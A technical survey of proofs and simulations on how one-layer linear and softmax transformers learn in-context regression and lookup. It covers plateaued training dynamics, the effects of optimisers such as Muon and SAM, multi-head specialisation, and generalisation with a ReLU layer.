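For long prompts, β·eⱼ approaches λⱼ(w·eⱼ) and γⱼ approaches λⱼ, so each term approaches (w·eⱼ)(eⱼ·x_query). The layer recovers the part of w that lies along the first m principal components and treats the rest as zero. Statisticians call this principal component regression, and they use it when the low-variance directions are too noisy to be worth fitting. In the final stage, the layer performs ordinary regression on all d components.

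Standard principal component regression computes its components from the data it is fitting, but training fixes both this layer's components and its preconditioner Γ⁻¹. If the inputs in a test prompt vary mostly along e₄, a layer that has learned only e₁ and e₂ will still not use that direction.

The average squared error on a plateau (without the factor ½ used earlier) is

L_m = tr(Λ) − Σ λⱼ²/γⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, m

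In the example with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues also used in their simulations, the total variance is 1 and the loss starts at 1. For the first direction, γ₁ = 0.4 + 1.4/31 = 0.445, so learning it lowers the loss by 0.16/0.445 = 0.359, to 0.641. The table lists all the plateaus. Its last two columns show the error of the same weights on individual tasks, with 31 examples in the test prompt, as a percentage of each task's label variance.

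| directions learned | loss, N = 31 | loss, very long prompts | error on a task along e₁ | error on a task along e₄ |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.6 | 6.2% | 102.6% |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.3 | 8.7% | 105.1% |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.1 | 11.0% | 107.4% |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0 | 12.7% | 17.7% |

Suppose training stops after three drops, when the loss is 0.210. The average loss has fallen more than 90% of the way from 1 to its final value, and the layer solves a new task along e₁ fairly well. But on a task along e₄, where the label depends only on the input entry with the lowest variance, its error is slightly more than 100% of the error of a model that always answers 0. The excess over 100% comes from chance correlations, among the 31 examples, between the fourth entry and the three that the layer has learned to use. A longer test prompt removes the excess, but the error never falls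 below 100%, because the layer's output doesn't depend on the fourth entry of the query.

This failure also affects ordinary tasks, because almost every vector drawn from N(0, I) has some component along e₄, and the half-trained layer drops it. The problem is hard to see in the average loss because the fourth entry accounts for only a tenth of the label variance. The merged version doesn't stop at these intermediate predictors, so at the same average loss it would make different errors on individual tasks.

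Errors along e₁ rise from 6.2% to 12.7% as training goes on. Each newly learned direction adds some sampling noise from the prompt, which increases the error on tasks that don't depend on that direction. The average error across tasks still falls.

### Rank, starting size and softmax

Real transformers usually give each head several pairs of key and query vectors. The number of pairs is the rank R, commonly chosen so that R·H = d. The rank doesn't change the 2^d resting points, but it changes how long training spends near them.

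In runs with eight input dimensions, nine heads and eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, Zhang, Singh and colleagues found eight clear plateaus at rank one. At rank two there were four, with 0, 2, 4 and 6 directions learned, and at rank four there were two, with 0 and 4 learned. The plateaus in between were brief or absent. All R pairs in a head share one value weight. The first pair learns slowly because that weight starts near zero, but once the weight has grown, the other pairs already have large gradients. A long plateau therefore occurs only when a new head has to start learning, after every R directions. By this reasoning, a single head of full rank would show only the initial plateau, much like the merged version.

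Larger starting weights shorten every plateau. With the largest weights the researchers tried, both versions lost their plateaus and the loss fell smoothly from the start. Practical networks often start with weights between the small and large extremes, and the simulated loss curves for intermediate sizes looked like a mixture of the two shapes. Small starting weights therefore partly cause the staircase, and a loss curve without a staircase does not show that the network learned all directions at the same speed.

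Several variations of the set-up left the main pattern intact:

- With eigenvalues 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, plateaus could still separate directions of equal variance, because each head had different random starting weights. Some runs skipped them.
- With 32 or 64 input dimensions and 127 examples, the curves were noisier but had similar shapes.
- With a loss at every position in the prompt, as in the experiments of Garg and colleagues, the formulas hold if the average of 1/N replaces 1/N. For prompt lengths spread evenly from 1 to 31, that average is about 0.13, so the layer shrinks its predictions as if every prompt had fewer than eight examples.

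Softmax attention showed the same contrast in simulation. On the four-dimensional data, the merged version had one abrupt drop in loss, while the separate rank-one version had several, with much slower phases between them. These runs have no accompanying derivation, so they support the general picture but don't confirm that the linear formulas hold for softmax.

Changing the distribution of tasks matters more. The theory assumes that task vectors average to zero, which keeps certain entries of the weight matrices at zero. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also trained merged layers on data in which between 20% and 100% of the prompts shared one fixed task vector. These layers partly learned to answer from the stored task without using the examples, which is called in-weight learning. The more prompts shared the fixed vector, the lower the training loss was right after the first drop. With this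 data, those weight entries no longer stay at zero, and the equations above don't apply.

### Other solvable models

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, found stages in a layer whose key and query weights *are* merged. In their tasks the label is a vector, y = Wx, and every task matrix W has the same eigenvectors as the input covariance. The weights that produce the output then form a d-by-d matrix P instead of a single number. If P and the key-query matrix Q also share those eigenvectors, each direction has its own pair of factors, pⱼ and qⱼ. For a symmetric start, where pⱼ = qⱼ, their product aⱼ follows a logistic equation:

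daⱼ/dt = 2ηT λⱼ² aⱼ (1 − γⱼaⱼ)

Here η is the learning rate and T is the number of training tasks in each pass. The solution is again a sigmoid, which levels off at 1/γⱼ. From a starting value a₀, the rise takes about ln(1/(γⱼa₀)) / (2ηTλⱼ²). The model still learns high-variance directions first, and the time still scales as λⱼ⁻², but it depends only logarithmically on a₀ because there are two factors instead of three.

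The stages disappear in the merged layer of Zhang, Singh and colleagues because all directions share the same value weights, not because keys and queries are merged. In Mainali and Teixeira's model, each direction has its own pair of weights that starts near zero, so the stages remain.

Their formula describes stochastic gradient descent in the limit of small steps, averaged over tasks and inputs. It closely matched their simulations, but it requires the shared eigenvectors, which the covariance estimated from a finite prompt has only approximately. They also note that the loss curve of a transformer trained on modular arithmetic has similar plateaus and drops. This is weak evidence for the same mechanism, since many processes can produce a stepped curve.

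Bai and Huang train only one factor by fixing the value weights at the identity matrix. The prediction is then linear in the remaining weights, so the loss is convex. Each combination of weights approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate given by the curvature of the loss in that direction. There is no saddle at zero and no delay that depends on the size of the starting weights. If there are fewer training prompts than weights and no penalty on large weights, the loss is flat in some directions, and the corresponding combinations of weights never move from their starting values.

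Two further papers extend the saddle-to-saddle account beyond this layer. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a common framework for fully connected, convolutional and attention networks, in which training moves from solutions that need few units (heads, in attention networks) to solutions that need more. In the model studied in *Focus and Dilution* (2026), the key and query weights stay near their small starting size during the first stage while other weights grow, because the gradient of the attention weights vanishes to first order at zero.

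### Other optimisers

The staircase also depends on using plain gradient descent. Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek adopted for its V4 language model, changes the gradient of each weight matrix before taking a step. Any matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the gradient's nonzero singular values to roughly one, so weak directions get about as large a step as strong ones.

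Dragutinović and colleagues analysed an idealised version, spectral gradient flow, on linear attention with separate rank-one keys and queries. From a tiny start, the size of every head grows at the same constant speed until it reaches its final value:

vⱼ(t) = min(t, γⱼ^(−1/3))

All the heads learn at once, and training avoids the saddles. For long prompts, the time to learn direction j is proportional to λⱼ^(−1/3), compared with λⱼ⁻² under ordinary gradient flow. In the four-dimensional example with N = 31, the directions finish at times 1.31, 1.43, 1.61 and 1.95. The last direction therefore takes about 1.5 times as long as the first, compared with 16 times as long under ordinary gradient flow.

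A half-trained layer also makes different errors under spectral gradient flow than under ordinary gradient flow. When spectral gradient flow has just finished learning e₁, the layer's prediction on a long prompt for a task along e₄ is already 22% of the correct label, and it rises to 74% by the end of training. Under ordinary gradient flow, the prediction would be almost zero at that stage.

The theorem assumes one head per direction, with the heads aligned to the eigenvectors from the start. Ordinary gradient flow aligns the heads by itself, but spectral updates amplify all directions equally, so the alignment assumption is stronger here. In simulations, the heads still learned together when their starting weights were not aligned.

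Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a milder change. It computes the gradient after moving the weights a small distance ρ uphill, which steers training away from narrow valleys in the loss. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, derived its effect on a small head in the same layer:

τ dv/dt = λⱼ²v² − (2ρ/√3) λⱼ²v

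The resting points remain the same and every direction learns more slowly at first, but the learning times become proportionally closer. In this theory, however, λⱼ² multiplies both terms, so a direction with variance 0.1 still needs at least 16 times as long as one with variance 0.4 from the same start. SAM can remove only the part of the gap that exceeds this ratio.

Because SAM requires a lot of computation, Gangavarapu and colleagues tried to imitate it by repeating training examples that a small model had been slow to learn. When they fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems this way, accuracy rose by up to 18% in relative terms. Repeating random examples did not help, so the extra training steps alone do not explain the gain. These experiments show that the method can work, but the researchers did not measure whether the language models learned separate directions as the linear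 theory describes.

Learning everything at once may make a transformer worse at unseen tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 for a step of +2. Training included steps of +1, −1, +3, −3 and +2, but not −2. With stochastic gradient descent, the network learned to continue the unseen −2 sequences almost as well as the +2 sequences. With the Muon optimizer, it learned the training steps but did poorly on −2. The network trained by gradient descent relied mostly on one head, while the Muon network used both heads more equally. This fits the idea that learning one head at a time encourages related tasks to share weights. However, the experiment covers only one small task, and in linear regression the two methods reach the same final predictor, so there they can differ on unseen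 tasks only if training stops early.

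## Proofs that softmax attention learns to find matching examples

Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023) proved in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* that gradient descent trains a softmax attention layer to find the examples that match the query and copy their label, provided that inputs repeat exactly. Later proofs use other inputs and more heads, and in some of them the trained layer instead smooths over many examples or takes a gradient step.

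### Two weights to follow

As in the model of Deng and colleagues, every input is one of K perpendicular unit features v₁, …, v_K. Each prompt has its own task w, drawn from a distribution with mean zero and identity covariance, and its labels are y = w·x with no noise. Prompts contain many more than K examples, so almost all of them include many copies of the query's feature.

Huang and colleagues use the reduced layer from the first section, fix its value weight at 1 and train only the d-by-d score matrix, here called Q. They start Q at zero and update it by ordinary gradient descent on the population loss. Fixing the value weight limits the layer little, because softmax weights sum to one and the output needs no rescaling. The lowest loss this restricted layer can reach is exponentially small in a power of K.

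When the query is v_k, the layer's behaviour depends on these numbers:

A_k = v_kᵀ Q v_k

B_k,n = v_nᵀ Q v_k, for every n other than k

A_k is the score of an example that shares the query's feature, and B_k,n is the score of an example with feature v_n. If every feature appears equally often in the prompt, the attention score of the query's own feature is

a_k = exp(A_k) / (exp(A_k) + Σ exp(B_k,n))

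The prediction is the sum of aₘ(w·vₘ) over all features. The labels of different features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the average squared error on this query is

E_k = (1 − a_k)² + Σ aₘ², summed over m ≠ k

With K = 100 and all the B weights at zero, this gives:

| A_k | attention on the query's feature | average squared error |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| log 100 ≈ 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
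| 2 log 100 ≈ 9.2 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Each training step adds ηα_k to A_k and ηβ_k,n to B_k,n, where

α_k = average of 1[query = v_k] · a_k · E_k

β_k,n = average of 1[query = v_k] · aₙ · (Σ aₘ² − aₙ − a_k(1 − a_k)), with the inner sum over m ≠ k

The bracket 1[query = v_k] equals 1 for prompts whose query is v_k and 0 for the rest. So A_k grows in proportion to how often v_k is the query, how much attention v_k already gets, and how large the remaining error is. None of these factors is negative, so A_k never falls. B_k,n falls when v_n gets a large share of the attention, but it can rise slightly when some other wrong feature gets much more.

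### Equally common features

At the start, every example has the same weight. With K = 100, α_k is then about 10⁻⁴ and each β_k,n is about −10⁻⁶, so A_k changes 99 times as fast as any single B_k,n. Holding the B weights at zero in the table is therefore a fair approximation.

Huang and colleagues divide training into two phases. The first takes at most on the order of K² log K / η steps, during which a_k rises from 1/K to a constant level. The second takes at most on the order of K log(K/√ε) / (ηε) further steps, during which the error falls to within ε of its minimum. The theorem holds when the prompt length is a sufficiently high power of K and ε is not too small relative to K. At the end of training, (1 − a_k)² is at most of order ε in all but an exponentially small share of prompts.

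The second phase can be much longer than the first. Under the update equations with K = 100, perfectly balanced prompts and a learning rate of 1, a_k reaches 0.5 after about 11,300 steps, 0.9 after about 18,300 and 0.99 after about 522,000. Growth is slow at first because a_k is small, and slows again later because the error driving it shrinks with the square of 1 − a_k.

### A rare feature

Real data are seldom balanced, so Huang and colleagues also study the case where one feature, v₁, makes up a constant share of all inputs and each of the others has a probability of order 1/K. Queries with v₁ skip the initial growth because v₁ already gets a large share of the attention. The error on these queries converges within about log(1/√ε) / (ηε) steps.

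Training has to correct poor initial predictions for rare features. Suppose v₁ makes up half of the inputs and 99 other features share the rest equally. When the query is a rare v_k, the untrained layer puts half its attention weight on v₁, whose label is unrelated to the answer. The average error is 1.24, worse than always answering 0.

The quickest way to lower the loss is therefore to stop attending to v₁. At the first step, B_k,1 falls about 20 times as fast as A_k rises. As the attention on v₁ shrinks, B_k,1 falls more slowly, because its rate is roughly proportional to a₁². A_k rises at a rate proportional to a_k, which is still about 1/K. The two rates are equal when a₁ is about 1/√K, or when B_k,1 is about −½ log K. After that, A_k rises faster than B_k,1 falls.

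The table applies the proof's thresholds to this example. The step counts are order-of-magnitude upper bounds on the length of each phase.

| phase | steps, at most of order | attention on v₁ at the end | attention on v_k at the end |
|--|--|--|--|
| (start) | | 50% | 0.5% |
| attention to the common feature falls | K^1.98 log K / η | 9% | 0.9% |
| the growth of A_k becomes the main change | K² log K / η | 9% | 8% |
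| attention to the query's feature grows | K^1.5 log K / η | 5% | 48% |
| the error converges | K log(K/√ε) / (ηε) | near 0 | near 100% |

The total has the same order as in the balanced case, so the common feature delays the rare ones by no more than a constant factor. But rare features still take at least about K times as long to learn as the common one. If training stops after the layer has learned the common feature but before it has learned the rare ones, it answers queries about v₁ correctly and fails on queries about rare features, whatever the task w is. The half-trained linear layer of the previous section instead failed on tasks that depend on low-variance directions.

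### Lookup and regression

Once a_k is close to 1, the prediction is close to w·v_k for every w. The weights in Q encode only which inputs match, and the label comes from the prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that w may lie outside the support of the training distribution. The guarantee covers new tasks of any size or direction, provided that the test inputs use the same features. Separate proofs address the case where the features are replaced at test time.

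We can infer little about regression from this success. Because the features are perpendicular, *any* assignment of labels to them is a linear rule, so the label of v₁ carries no information about the label of v₂. The only thing to learn in this model is therefore to copy the matching label, and no method can work out the query's label if its feature is missing from the prompt.

Given an input such as 2v₁, a regression method would double its prediction for v₁, since the rule is linear. The matching layer, however, still gives nearly all its weight to the examples with v₁, so it outputs the same label as it does for v₁.

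When inputs do not repeat, the closest equivalent of matching is to copy the label of the most similar example, as a one-nearest-neighbor classifier does. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can train one softmax attention layer to behave like this classifier, even though the loss is not convex. The result supports the view that softmax training can produce a general lookup procedure that includes exact matching as a special case.

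### Nonlinear tasks

A lookup procedure can work even when the rule is nonlinear. *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) extends the proof to Lipschitz functions, whose values at two inputs differ by at most a constant ℓ times the distance between the inputs. The proof also requires every feature to have at least one other feature whose label differs from its own by about that maximum. If the labels did not differ, attending to the wrong feature would not increase the loss, so training would not correct it.

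The features no longer have to be perpendicular, but they must be separated by a distance of order Δ. The rest of the set-up matches that of Huang and colleagues, with one head, a merged key-query matrix that starts at zero, a fixed value weight of 1, and prompts in which all features are about equally common. The proof also treats each input as exactly equal to one of the features.

The growth of A_k has nearly the same form as before, proportional to a_k(1 − a_k)², but now with an extra factor ℓ²Δ². Steeper functions and better separated features make a misplaced weight more costly, which speeds up training. The step counts for reaching a loss of order ε² are

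K log(K/ε) / (η δ² ℓ² Δ²), if ℓ is at most of order 1/(Δδ)

K log(KℓΔ/ε) / (η ε δ² ℓ² Δ²), if ℓ is larger

where δ bounds how far a feature's share of the prompt may stray from its expected value. Above the threshold, gradients are large early on, and training needs a slow final stage to bring the error down. This adds the factor 1/ε. Very steep functions can still train faster overall, because ℓ² is also in the denominator.

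After training, 1 − a_k is of order ε, and the squared error is of order ε² for any function in the class, including functions absent from training. Li and colleagues tested the theory with cosine functions on four features in 15 dimensions, with 100 examples per prompt. The loss was close to zero by epoch 250 with ℓ = 0.1 and by epoch 200 with ℓ = 1. The network in these runs also had a feed-forward layer and layer normalisation, which the theory leaves out, so the pattern still holds with these components added. However, the theory is about large K, and these runs used only four features.

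### One head for each part of the problem

In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) replace the repeated features with normally distributed inputs, so no two examples match exactly, and add noise to the labels. Each label is now a list of I numbers. After a fixed rotation, each number depends on its own block of input coordinates, so a prompt contains I separate regression problems. The layer has H ≥ I heads, and gradient flow on the population loss trains the key, query, value and output weights as separate matrices.

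The proof follows two numbers for every head and problem: ω, the strength of the key-query weights on that problem's coordinates, and μ, the strength of the output for its label. There are three phases:

- During warm-up, the loss hardly falls. For each problem, the head with the largest μ gains ω fastest, and a larger ω in turn raises its μ faster. A small initial lead therefore widens.
- During emergence, the leading head's weights grow abruptly and the loss on that problem drops. The other heads' outputs for it stay small.
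- During convergence, the leading head approaches the weights that would be best for a single head trained on that problem alone.

The time until a problem emerges is inversely proportional to the starting value of ω, so halving that value doubles the time.

The gain over a single head comes from not having to share. A head's total attention strength, the sum of its squared ω values, is best kept at about 1, because raising it makes the attention weights more uneven and lets in more label noise. A single head must split this budget among all I problems, whereas separate heads can each spend it on one. Take three problems of equal size, with as much noise as signal in each label. The leading terms of the error formulas, as a share of the signal variance, are:

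| examples per prompt | best single head | three heads after training |
|--|--|--|
| 10 per input dimension | 35% | 15% |
| 100 per input dimension | 5.2% | 1.8% |

The ratio approaches H = 3 as prompts grow, the factor that Chen and colleagues prove. They also show that when H = I and all the problems are alike, the trained layer is within a constant factor of the best layer whose heads have equal strength and equal overlap with one another.

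The starting weights must satisfy strict conditions. The scores do not depend on the labels, the values do not depend on the inputs, and the matrices are already aligned with the fixed directions that separate the problems. Gradient flow preserves this structure, so the proof does not need to show how training would find it. Key and query strengths must start equal, and all strengths must start small and positive. For each problem, one head must also start stronger than the others by a constant fraction, so the starting weights determine which head specialises in that problem.

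The trained heads spread their attention over many examples rather than looking up a match. The sum of the squared attention weights ends near e/N, the value the layer would get by averaging evenly over about 37% of the examples. Chen and colleagues prove that concentrating on a few examples is worse when labels are noisy, and they contrast this with the matching layer of Huang and colleagues. The difference comes more from the inputs than from the noise. When features repeat, a matching layer spreads its weight over the roughly N/K copies of the query's feature, so noise would average out there too. Continuous inputs have no copies, so narrow attention would rely on only one or two noisy labels.

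Averaging over similar examples also causes errors on new kinds of task. The optimal single head trained on linear problems in d dimensions multiplies its averaged label by about √d to correct its scale. If the new rule has a constant term, the head magnifies that term by √d, and it shrinks quadratic terms by about the same factor. In 25 dimensions, it would turn the rule y = 1 + w·x into roughly 5 + w·x. So this head generalises to new values of w but not to new forms of rule, whereas the layer that copies labels from exact matches generalises to both.

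### Heads with opposite signs

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from ordinary random weights. It uses the Adam optimiser to train softmax layers with one to four heads. Each prompt contains a single regression problem with five input dimensions, 40 examples and some label noise.

In every trained head, the part of the key-query matrix that compares inputs was close to ω times the identity matrix, and the output used only the label, multiplied by a number μ. Within a head, ω and μ had the same sign. With two or more heads, some became positive and others negative, ω had about the same magnitude in all of them, and the μ values summed to about zero. In one run with four heads, two negative heads together balanced one positive head, and the fourth had weights near zero.

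All such layers compute nearly the same prediction. If γ is the common size of ω and μ is now the total output weight of the positive heads, it is

ŷ = μ · (average label with weights ∝ exp(γ xᵢ·x_query) − average label with weights ∝ exp(−γ xᵢ·x_query))

When γ is small, exp(γs) is close to 1 + γs. Each average then consists of the plain mean of the labels plus or minus a small correction. The subtraction cancels the plain mean and leaves

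ŷ ≈ (2μγ/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x_query

where x̄ is the mean of the inputs in the prompt. This is one step of gradient descent on w from zero, with learning rate 2μγ, except that the inputs have their mean subtracted. He and colleagues call it debiased gradient descent. On long prompts with inputs centred on zero, it is almost the same as the ordinary step. On the three-example prompt in the first section, where the mean input is far from zero, it predicts 1.22 instead of 3.

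The trained two-head layer had γ ≈ 0.127 and μ ≈ 3.50, which gives a learning rate of 0.887. The theoretical optimum for this noise level and prompt length is 0.879.

One head cannot do the same, because nothing cancels the mean label. With a small ω, the useful correction would be much smaller than the mean label, and a large μ would amplify both. The single head instead converged to ω ≈ 0.52, close to the value of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 in Chen and colleagues' smoothing solution. Under He and colleagues' approximate loss, the best single head in this setting has an error of about 27% of the signal variance, compared with 12% for two or more heads.

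The two papers also differ on what an extra head does on the same problem. In Chen and colleagues' setup, key and query strengths start equal and stay equal, so ω can never become negative and the second head fades away. From a random start, the second head can take the opposite sign, which changes the model from a smoother into one that performs a gradient step. The specialisation result is therefore proved only for one family of starting weights, and ordinary training can find a better solution.

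The evidence for the opposing heads is partly experimental. He and colleagues observed the diagonal key-query weights and the label-only outputs, and then assumed this form in their analysis. For long prompts and weights that are not too large, they prove that the loss is close to

1 + σ² − 2 μ·ω + Σ μ_h μ_j [ω_h ω_j + ((1 + σ²)/N) exp(d ω_h ω_j)]

where σ² is the noise variance, μ·ω is the sum of μ_h ω_h over the heads, and the last sum runs over all pairs of heads h and j, including h = j. Early in training, when the weights are small, the exponential is close to 1 and contributes a penalty on the square of the summed μ values, which pushes that sum towards zero. The term −2 μ·ω pushes each head's μ and ω towards the same sign. Later, the higher powers in the exponential favour equal sizes of ω across heads.

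The approximate loss keeps falling as γ shrinks towards zero and μ grows to compensate. Training moves slowly in this direction without reaching the limit, so the exact γ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. He et al. derive the complete training path only for two heads with specified starting weights. They also bound the error of the ideal debiased step relative to that of the best possible estimator, in the limit of many dimensions and examples. At the noise level and ratio of dimensions to examples in their experiments, the bound is about 2.1 times the best possible error, and this ratio grows without limit as the noise disappears.

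The softmax layers kept improving as test prompts grew to 100 examples, but the error of a linear layer began to rise beyond the training length of 40. This linear layer had a fixed factor of 1/40 in its weights, whereas the one that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed divides by the actual prompt length. The advantage seems to come from normalisation rather than the exponential. He and colleagues replaced the exponential with other functions, such as 1 + tanh(x), but kept the division by the total. These layers learned opposing heads with learning rates between 0.88 and 1.01 and also handled longer prompts.

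When the input dimensions were correlated, two heads still took opposite signs, but a matrix reflecting the input covariance replaced the identity matrix, so the layer performed a preconditioned version of the debiased step. When a prompt contained several regression problems, different heads handled different problems if there were enough heads, but individual heads handled more than one at once if there were somewhat fewer heads than problems.

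### Training on intermediate targets

In the proofs so far, the training signal is the query's label, which doesn't specify which method the layer should use. Two papers from 2026 study training with more guidance. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a transformer that predicts from several nearest examples and produces intermediate results before its answer. The authors construct suitable weights by hand, then prove that gradient descent recovers this construction when the training target is only the correct state after the first step. Earlier proofs of this kind usually supplied several intermediate states. The value matrix stays fixed throughout training.

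*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* proves that training converges when a single softmax attention layer is trained to reproduce one ordinary gradient step. With weights initialized at zero, the training loss shrinks by at least a constant factor per training step. Applying the trained layer repeatedly gives a multi-layer model that performs many gradient steps. Both results show that gradient descent can fit a chosen procedure, but they are weaker evidence about which procedure a network would learn from labels alone.

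### Long prompts and preconditioning

Softmax attention can act linearly without opposing heads if the inputs are normally distributed and the prompt is very long. Weighting a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ by exp(a·x) moves its mean to Σa and leaves its shape unchanged. The softmax average of the inputs therefore approaches a linear function of the query as the prompt grows. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* uses this fact to prove a convergence result that allows unequal input variances. A set of K repeated features lacks this property, so a softmax layer can learn lookup when the inputs come from such a set and regression when they are normally distributed.

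*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* uses the same fact to prove global convergence for any number of softmax layers trained together. With infinitely many examples, the loss of one layer becomes

constant + ½ ‖U Σ Vᵀ Σ^½ − X‖²

where U holds the value weights, V the merged key-query weights and X the correction that the layer must learn. The covariance Σ distorts this loss, and directions with little variance learn slowly. The authors rescale the weights so that the product U Σ Vᵀ Σ^½ becomes a plain product of two new matrices, and they run gradient descent on those. In the original weights, this amounts to preconditioned gradient descent. For a variant called Hera-PSD, they prove that the excess error falls exponentially with the number of steps, down to a floor that shrinks roughly as 1/n for n training examples. The bound does not worsen with depth.

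The theorem requires small, balanced random starting weights, a penalty on the weights, a fixed final readout and a symmetric positive definite matrix X. More importantly for unseen tasks, all the data come from one fixed linear map, which the network stores in its weights. The theorem removes an obstacle to training deep softmax networks, but because this is in-weight learning, it doesn't show that they would learn a new w from a prompt.

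The authors also tested their method by training three-layer networks to forecast the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. After 4,096 updates, the test error was 0.27 for Hera-PSD, 1.83 for Muon and 2.22 for AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. The simpler method Hera, which has no convergence guarantee, had the lowest error, at 0.04.

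## Proofs for attention followed by a nonlinear layer

In a standard transformer, a feed-forward layer follows each attention layer and applies a nonlinear function to each column separately. The proofs about softmax attention in the previous section leave this layer out. The 2024 paper *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* includes it, and proves that a network trained on a small share of a family of tasks solves the rest.

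### Tasks built from pairs of patterns

Each input is the sum of a relevant pattern and a smaller amount of an irrelevant one:

x = μⱼ + κν

There are K relevant patterns, μ₁, …, μ_K. All the patterns, relevant and irrelevant, are perpendicular to one another and have the same length β. The number κ is random and lies between −½ and ½.

Each task is defined by an ordered pair of distinct relevant patterns, so there are K(K − 1) tasks. Inputs with the first pattern have label +1, inputs with the second have label −1, and inputs with any other relevant pattern get a random label. On average, a fraction α of the examples in a training prompt contain one of the task's two patterns, and the rest are noise. A query has a definite answer only if it contains one of these two patterns.

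The prompt passes through one softmax attention head with separate key and query matrices, then through a layer of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. Each neuron has a fixed random sign, so about half of them count towards the answer +1 and the rest towards −1. Stochastic gradient descent trains all the other weights on the hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1.

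### Which tasks training must include

The theorem needs a coverage condition on the training tasks. Each relevant pattern must be labeled +1 in k training tasks and −1 in k others, where k is at least 1 and is the same for every pattern.

A cycle of K tasks satisfies this. With K = 6, and with the pattern labelled +1 written first, the training tasks can be (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (5, 6) and (6, 1). There are 30 tasks in all, so 24 remain unseen. Six of these reverse the labels of a training task, as (2, 1) does. The other 18, such as (1, 4), pair patterns that never served together in training. The training tasks make up K/(K(K − 1)) = 1/(K − 1) of the total, which is a fifth here and about 1% for K = 100. (The paper prints this fraction as (K − 1)^(−1/2), which doesn't match the count.)

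Training on (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) would violate the condition, because odd-numbered patterns would always have the label +1 and even-numbered patterns −1. A network could then fit every training prompt by memorising one label per pattern, without using the examples, and it would get both labels wrong on (2, 1). In the cycle, each pattern has each label equally often, so the query's pattern alone gives no information about the answer.

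In simulations with a one-layer network, the error on new tasks was substantial with fewer than K training tasks and close to zero once the cycle was complete. It stayed close to zero when the researchers added more tasks at random. Random additions usually upset the exact balance, so training on every pattern with both labels probably matters more than training on them equally often.

The unseen tasks are new combinations of familiar parts. So were the held-out pairs of bits in the experiments of Abedsoltan and colleagues, where transformers mostly failed when they had to answer directly. Those labels depended on both secret bits, whereas here the query contains only one of the task's two patterns. A model can solve all 30 tasks with the same rule, by finding the examples with the query's pattern and giving their label.

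### What each layer learns

Attention learns the first half of this rule. After training, the key and query matrices map each column mainly onto its own relevant pattern. The component along that pattern grows to order √(log K). The components along all other patterns, including the irrelevant ones, are smaller by a factor of roughly K. A matching example's score is the product of two large components, so it is of order log K, and the softmax exponentiates it into a power of K. The total weight on non-matching examples therefore falls below order 1/K^C, for any constant C above 1.

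The ReLU layer then responds to the labels. The prompt represents the label +1 by a vector q and −1 by −q. A constant share of the neurons develop large weights, which have one part for inputs and one for labels. The input part points almost exactly along the average of the K relevant patterns, which has the same inner product, β²/K, with each pattern and so doesn't distinguish between them. The label part points along q in neurons that raise the output and along −q in those that lower it. If the matching examples have the label +1, the neurons that raise the output respond more strongly, so the output is positive whichever pattern the query contains.

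Removing neurons confirms that they have these different roles. The paper proves that deleting all the neurons with small weights adds an error of at most order 1/√K, whereas deleting a fraction R of those with large weights produces an error of at least order R. In a simulation, about 15% of the neurons had small weights, and the error began to rise once pruning went beyond them.

These tasks don't need a nonlinear layer, because once attention has found the matching examples, a linear readout of their label vectors would have the correct sign. The theorem shows that gradient descent still finds the matching rule when ReLU neurons are present, but it gives no example of a task that requires them.

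### Prompt length and training time

For an error of order ε on all K(K − 1) tasks, the theorem requires

- training prompts with at least order log K / α examples
- test prompts with at least order 1/α′ examples, where at least a share α′/2 of them contains the query's pattern
- a number of training steps of order K √(log K) / (η (αβ)^(2/3)), where η is the learning rate.

It also needs at least order K² log K neurons, and batches of at least order log K times the larger of K and 1/ε².

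If α falls from 0.8 to 0.1, training prompts must be 8 times as long, and training takes 4 times as many steps, since 8^(2/3) = 4. The network therefore processes 32 times as many examples in total. In simulations, prompt length and the number of steps both followed these powers of α. Doubling the number of patterns, K, roughly quadruples the number of tasks but only slightly more than doubles the number of steps.

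The researchers also compared their trained network with logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, using the examples in the prompt as training data. With α′ = 0.8 the network had no significant advantage, but with α′ = 0.6 it needed the fewest examples, as the analysis of the attention layer would suggest. The network learned during training which directions to ignore, while the other methods have to infer this from a prompt full of random labels.

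### New patterns made from old ones

A second theorem replaces the patterns at test time. The new relevant patterns must again be perpendicular and of length β, and each must be a combination of the old ones,

μ′ = k₁μ₁ + … + k_K μ_K, with k₁ + … + k_K ≥ 1

The new irrelevant patterns must be combinations of the old irrelevant ones. The error on tasks built from the new patterns is then still of order ε without further training.

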